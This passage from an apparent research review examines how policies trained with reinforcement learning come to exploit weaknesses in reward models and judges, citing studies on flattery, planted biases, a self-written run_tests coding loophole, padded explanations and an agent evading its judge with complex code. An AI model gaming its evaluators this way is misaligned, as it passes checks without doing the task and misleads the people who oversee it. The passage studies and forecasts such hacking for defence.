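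The gap in this formula differs from the gap measured with counterfactual pairs. The formula compares responses that the policy writes, so its gap also includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the feature.

Strong optimization can also reverse the direction of the change. In an invented example, half of a policy's answers flatter the user. Answers without flattery all score 0.5. Of the flattering answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5, for an average of 0.05. Weaker optimization, with λ at 2, makes flattery slightly rarer. Stronger optimization, with λ at 0.5, multiplies the odds of flattery by about 81, so 99% of answers end up flattering. An auditor who looked only at average scores would have predicted less flattery.

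Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler rule about average scores on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers ran best-of-n with a different policy, agreement became more common on those questions as n grew and less common on the others, as the rule predicts. This is good evidence that a weakness measured in advance can predict the direction of drift, but they tested only one exploit type, which they had chosen beforehand.

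### The policy has to produce the behaviour

A policy can't learn to exploit a preference for something it never writes. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how much it matters how often the model writes the rewarded thing before training. The company, which hosts AI training, had a small Llama chat model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, with a different word in each run.

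| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

With 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" would at first have appeared about once every five steps, yet it was in 47.7% of stories by step 100. At one in a million, the rate given earlier for triple spacing, a word would appear only about once in 7,800 steps, so the evidence doesn't establish Prime Intellect's conclusion that no behaviour is too rare to exploit and that rarity only slows its spread.

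Rarity may also explain why a policy failed to learn an exploit in two runs of a study with more realistic exploits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge. One copy of a 27B Qwen model graded each response against written criteria. A second copy added 0.5 to the score if the response had a chosen feature, which was either certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a rigid format. They trained a 4B Qwen policy with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It didn't learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the rigid format in medical answers, and they suspect it produced these too rarely to learn them.

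Some behaviours are also hard for a policy to produce even when prompted. The same policy produced the rigid format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. In the one run where the format spread, it did so unusually slowly. Its share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The formula for the optimized policy gives the size of the bonus a large effect on where training ends, but it doesn't describe how fast a limited model gets there. A forecaster can easily run the same check by prompting the starting policy for each suspected exploit and counting how often it succeeds.

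### The exploit has to compete with honest improvement

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) bases a method for detecting reward hacking on the premise that hacking happens when exploiting a loophole is easier than doing the task. Prime Intellect tested a similar idea by varying the task and keeping the exploit the same. The policy wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas" and received a hidden bonus for using the word "silver".

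When the policy had to satisfy every rule to earn any points for the task, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its responses after 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, the policy always satisfied it, and "silver" took 47 steps to reach the same level. It took 77 steps when the policy earned partial credit on seven rules and could improve gradually. This kind of training relies on differences in reward between responses, and if every response earns the same points for the task, the only remaining difference is the hidden bonus.

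For the same reason, a rule meant to block an exploit can encourage it. Prime Intellect banned the letter "v" to block the word "silver", but so many other words contain "v" that the policy's score on the task stopped improving, and the policy turned to "silver" instead. Telling the policy not to write about metals also backfired, causing its use of "silver" to rise sharply at step 41 instead of step 64.

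An exploit can benefit from honest improvement as well as compete with it. Using responses from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began, Wang, Hao and colleagues divided the odds of a feature appearing in successful responses by its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
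|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, policies tended to start using the weakness earlier when the ratio was higher. When a feature tends to accompany failure, as self-praise did, training on the task makes it less frequent, which counteracts the bonus. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. This pattern also means that a policy can learn to use two equally strong weaknesses in the same judge hundreds of steps apart, for reasons that can't be found in the judge's training history.

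### The training settings have to let it spread

A policy's behaviour changes throughout training, so its starting rate of exploitation doesn't determine when an exploit will take over. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to forecast this from a few runs that use less compute. They studied two loopholes in programming exercises. In the main one, the prompt names run_tests as the function that will check the policy's code but doesn't show its definition, so the policy can earn full reward by writing its own run_tests that is easy to pass. In the other, the policy can pass by memorizing the examples in the prompt.

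The data come from 325 training runs with 33 recipes, which differ in features such as model size, problem order, learning rate and the number of responses per problem. *Onset* is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack the reward. A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner. For a given starting policy, onset came earlier when the policy wrote more responses per problem. It also tended to come earlier when easy problems were placed first, perhaps because correct answers then became scarce later in training and competed less with hacks.

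In the experiment on forest stories, the starting rate predicted the order almost perfectly. Only the rewarded word changed in that experiment, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes. The starting rate may therefore be a good guide to which of several exploits a given run will reach first, but a poor guide to which of several runs will be exploited first.

SimHack ignores the policy's billions of weights. For each programming problem it tracks only the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. Each simulated step draws responses from these probabilities for the problems that the recipe would use, and then updates the probabilities for all problems:

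S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) ⊙ S_t + β(B_t).

Here S_t holds the probabilities at step t, and B_t holds the outcomes just drawn. ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∝ means rescaling so that each problem's probabilities add up to one. The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies the policy already has. The β term adds new ones, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. An outcome counts for more the further its reward is from the average for the same problem. The program itself updates the logarithms of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. α and β are fitted to the step-by-step records of real runs.

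In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using one recipe. It then forecast onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, using samples taken from that model before training but none taken during training.

| Basis for the forecast | Average error in median onset | Correlation with the true order of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack, fitted to ten small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
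| Five real runs of the recipe being forecast | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack outperformed five real runs of the recipe in question, probably because onset varies so much by chance that five runs give a poor estimate of the median. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for each large run.

The 11.3% is an average, and errors for individual recipes reached 19%. One recipe had an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues record such runs as reaching onset at the final step, which makes them easy to predict. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

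They also used SimHack to choose four problem orders that looked likely to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. A developer could use such forecasts without knowing how to close the loophole.

SimHack forecasts when a known exploit will take over, but not which exploit it will be. The researchers knew both loopholes and had written detectors for them, and policies in the reference runs had already used them. The loopholes were also in the tests for a programming task, so the results are not direct evidence about a learned evaluator's preferences.

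Judging by the second loophole, predicting which exploit will dominate seems harder. Among responses that passed only the examples in the prompt, faulty attempts at a real solution were fairly common and clear cases of memorized answers were much rarer, yet memorized answers came to dominate. This is possibly because memorizing works on almost any problem, while a faulty program passes the examples by luck, so memorizing is the only one of the two that the policy can learn to reuse.

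### An exploit without a preference in the evaluator

Even a complete list of an evaluator's weaknesses can leave out the habit a policy ends up with. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues described earlier, four outside reward models scored responses without the word "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar, but best-of-n still selected more and more responses containing it.

The policy caused this, because its good responses tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones didn't. When GPT-4.1 ranked four of the policy's responses to each prompt, those with "AI" had an average rank of 1.73, compared with 2.59 for those without. The reward models also gave the responses with "AI" higher average scores, because the better content outweighed any penalty for the word.

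In an invented example, a reward model deducts 0.5 points for a certain word, but responses containing it otherwise score 2 points higher on average, so they still lead by 1.5 points. With λ at 1, optimization multiplies the odds of these responses by about 4.5. If the word started in 20% of responses, it ends up in 53%.

A reward model's base model, preference data and loss would not show whether a policy will learn to use a weakness, and neither would counterfactual pairs. A forecaster would have to sample the starting policy and compare the average scores of responses with and without the feature that the weakness rewards. This comparison is useful for predicting what the policy will do because optimization also reinforces a feature when other traits that accompany it raise the score. It is a poor test of whether the weakness exists, since those other traits could account for the difference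 in scores.

A new evaluator can also learn to reward the policy's habit. Hahm and colleagues built preference pairs from this policy's responses. In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of the policy's responses with "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

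The researchers then used the biased preference data with policies in which "AI" had no link to quality. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% for a Qwen policy and from 11% to 15% for a Llama policy, measured when each policy's responses were at their best. So a biased evaluator was enough to make the word more common, but its use increased much more when the policy's own good responses already contained it. This comparison is loose because the policies and reward models were built from different base models, and the researchers measured them at different points in training.

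Hahm and colleagues do not settle whether such links between a habit and quality arise in ordinary training. Weak links are probably common, since a model's careful and careless answers surely differ in style.

### Checking an audit against what policies learn

A fair way to test an audit is to list an evaluator's weaknesses, train policies against the evaluator, and measure both the share of listed weaknesses that the policies exploit and the share of the policies' exploits that were on the list. If an audit lists 20 weaknesses and a policy learns five exploits, four of them listed, the policy used a fifth of the listed weaknesses, and the list covered 80% of the exploits. A developer who wants to avoid surprises cares mostly about the second figure.

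The experiment with planted biases gives a figure of the first kind, six out of eight. That figure may be too high for ordinary weaknesses, because each planted bias added the same bonus every time the judge detected the feature, and a natural bias may be weaker or less consistent. The experiment can't give a figure of the second kind because it tracked only the planted exploit in each run.

Separate studies of the Skywork reward model provide some evidence about weaknesses that nobody planted. The model tended to give longer answers higher scores on general prompts, and the policies that Li and colleagues trained against it learned to ramble. It also scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged ones, but in the experiments by Lamparth and colleagues, the policy became more confident only after they penalized length. Policies therefore learned to use one of these two weaknesses under the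 unaltered reward. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and different researchers trained the policies with different settings.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete comparison of an audit with later training, though mostly with hand-built evaluators. The policy had to name the facts that explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The programs were simple enough for a computer to find every correct explanation, so the researchers always knew the true score.

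They made seven kinds of flawed evaluator and audited most of them on prepared explanations before training. The main measure was *selection error*, the probability that the evaluator prefers the worse of two explanations. The table shows four of the evaluators. The true score started at 0.73, and training on the exact score raised it to 0.87.

| What the evaluator did | Selection error | True score after training | What happened |
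|---|---|---|---|
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 | Nearly every response got full marks, so learning stopped |
| Checked that the named facts were enough | 0.21 | 0.64–0.67 | The policy padded its explanations with irrelevant facts |
| Misread 15% of the facts at random | 0.14 | 0.65–0.68 | Learning was diluted |
| Confused a few similar facts | 0.03 | 0.81–0.84 | Little or no harm |

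Ranking the evaluators by selection error alone would have put them in the wrong order, because the one with the highest error did less damage than the one that policies exploited by padding their answers. The researchers also needed to know whether the evaluator scored too generously or too harshly, and how often all the responses in a group got the same reward, which they could learn from a short pilot run. Together, these measures predicted the kind of failure. A language model judge was a useful test because its generous early scores had led the researchers to expect hacking. The audit found that it ranked explanations fairly well, and the policy trained against it ended at 0.87, level with the exact score.

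The size of the damage was much harder to predict. Checking only that the named facts were enough lowered the policy's score by about 0.22 points in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten later runs with other software, models and settings. Tests of several possible explanations did not account for the difference. However, a weak starting policy lost almost nothing, while a better-prepared version of the same model lost 0.09, so a policy may need some skill before it can exploit a weakness.

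An audit on fixed responses can also become outdated as the policy changes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked medical answers against lists of criteria. Early in training, stronger judges found that about 39% of the criteria it newly counted as met were not met. By the end, that share was about 25 percentage points higher for policies of three different sizes, so an audit of early responses would have underestimated the later error rate.

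*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 90.2% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims. A judge using the criteria preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. Anyone who added up the weights before training could have predicted the longer answers.

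Other exploits appear only once a policy finds them. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent trained against the judge learned to get past it by filling its actions with increasingly complex code. Adding more judges isn't a complete safeguard, because a group of judges keeps whatever biases its members share (*Judging the Judges*, 2026). *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looks for an earlier sign, the policy's growing ability to predict what the evaluator will accept, but that also requires training to have begun.

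Lamparth and colleagues show that a developer can tell whether a correction to a reward model worked by examining responses from optimized policies and tracking several features at once. They recommend using at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. Best-of-n is enough for a first check and needs no training, so a developer could run it on every candidate evaluator before choosing one.
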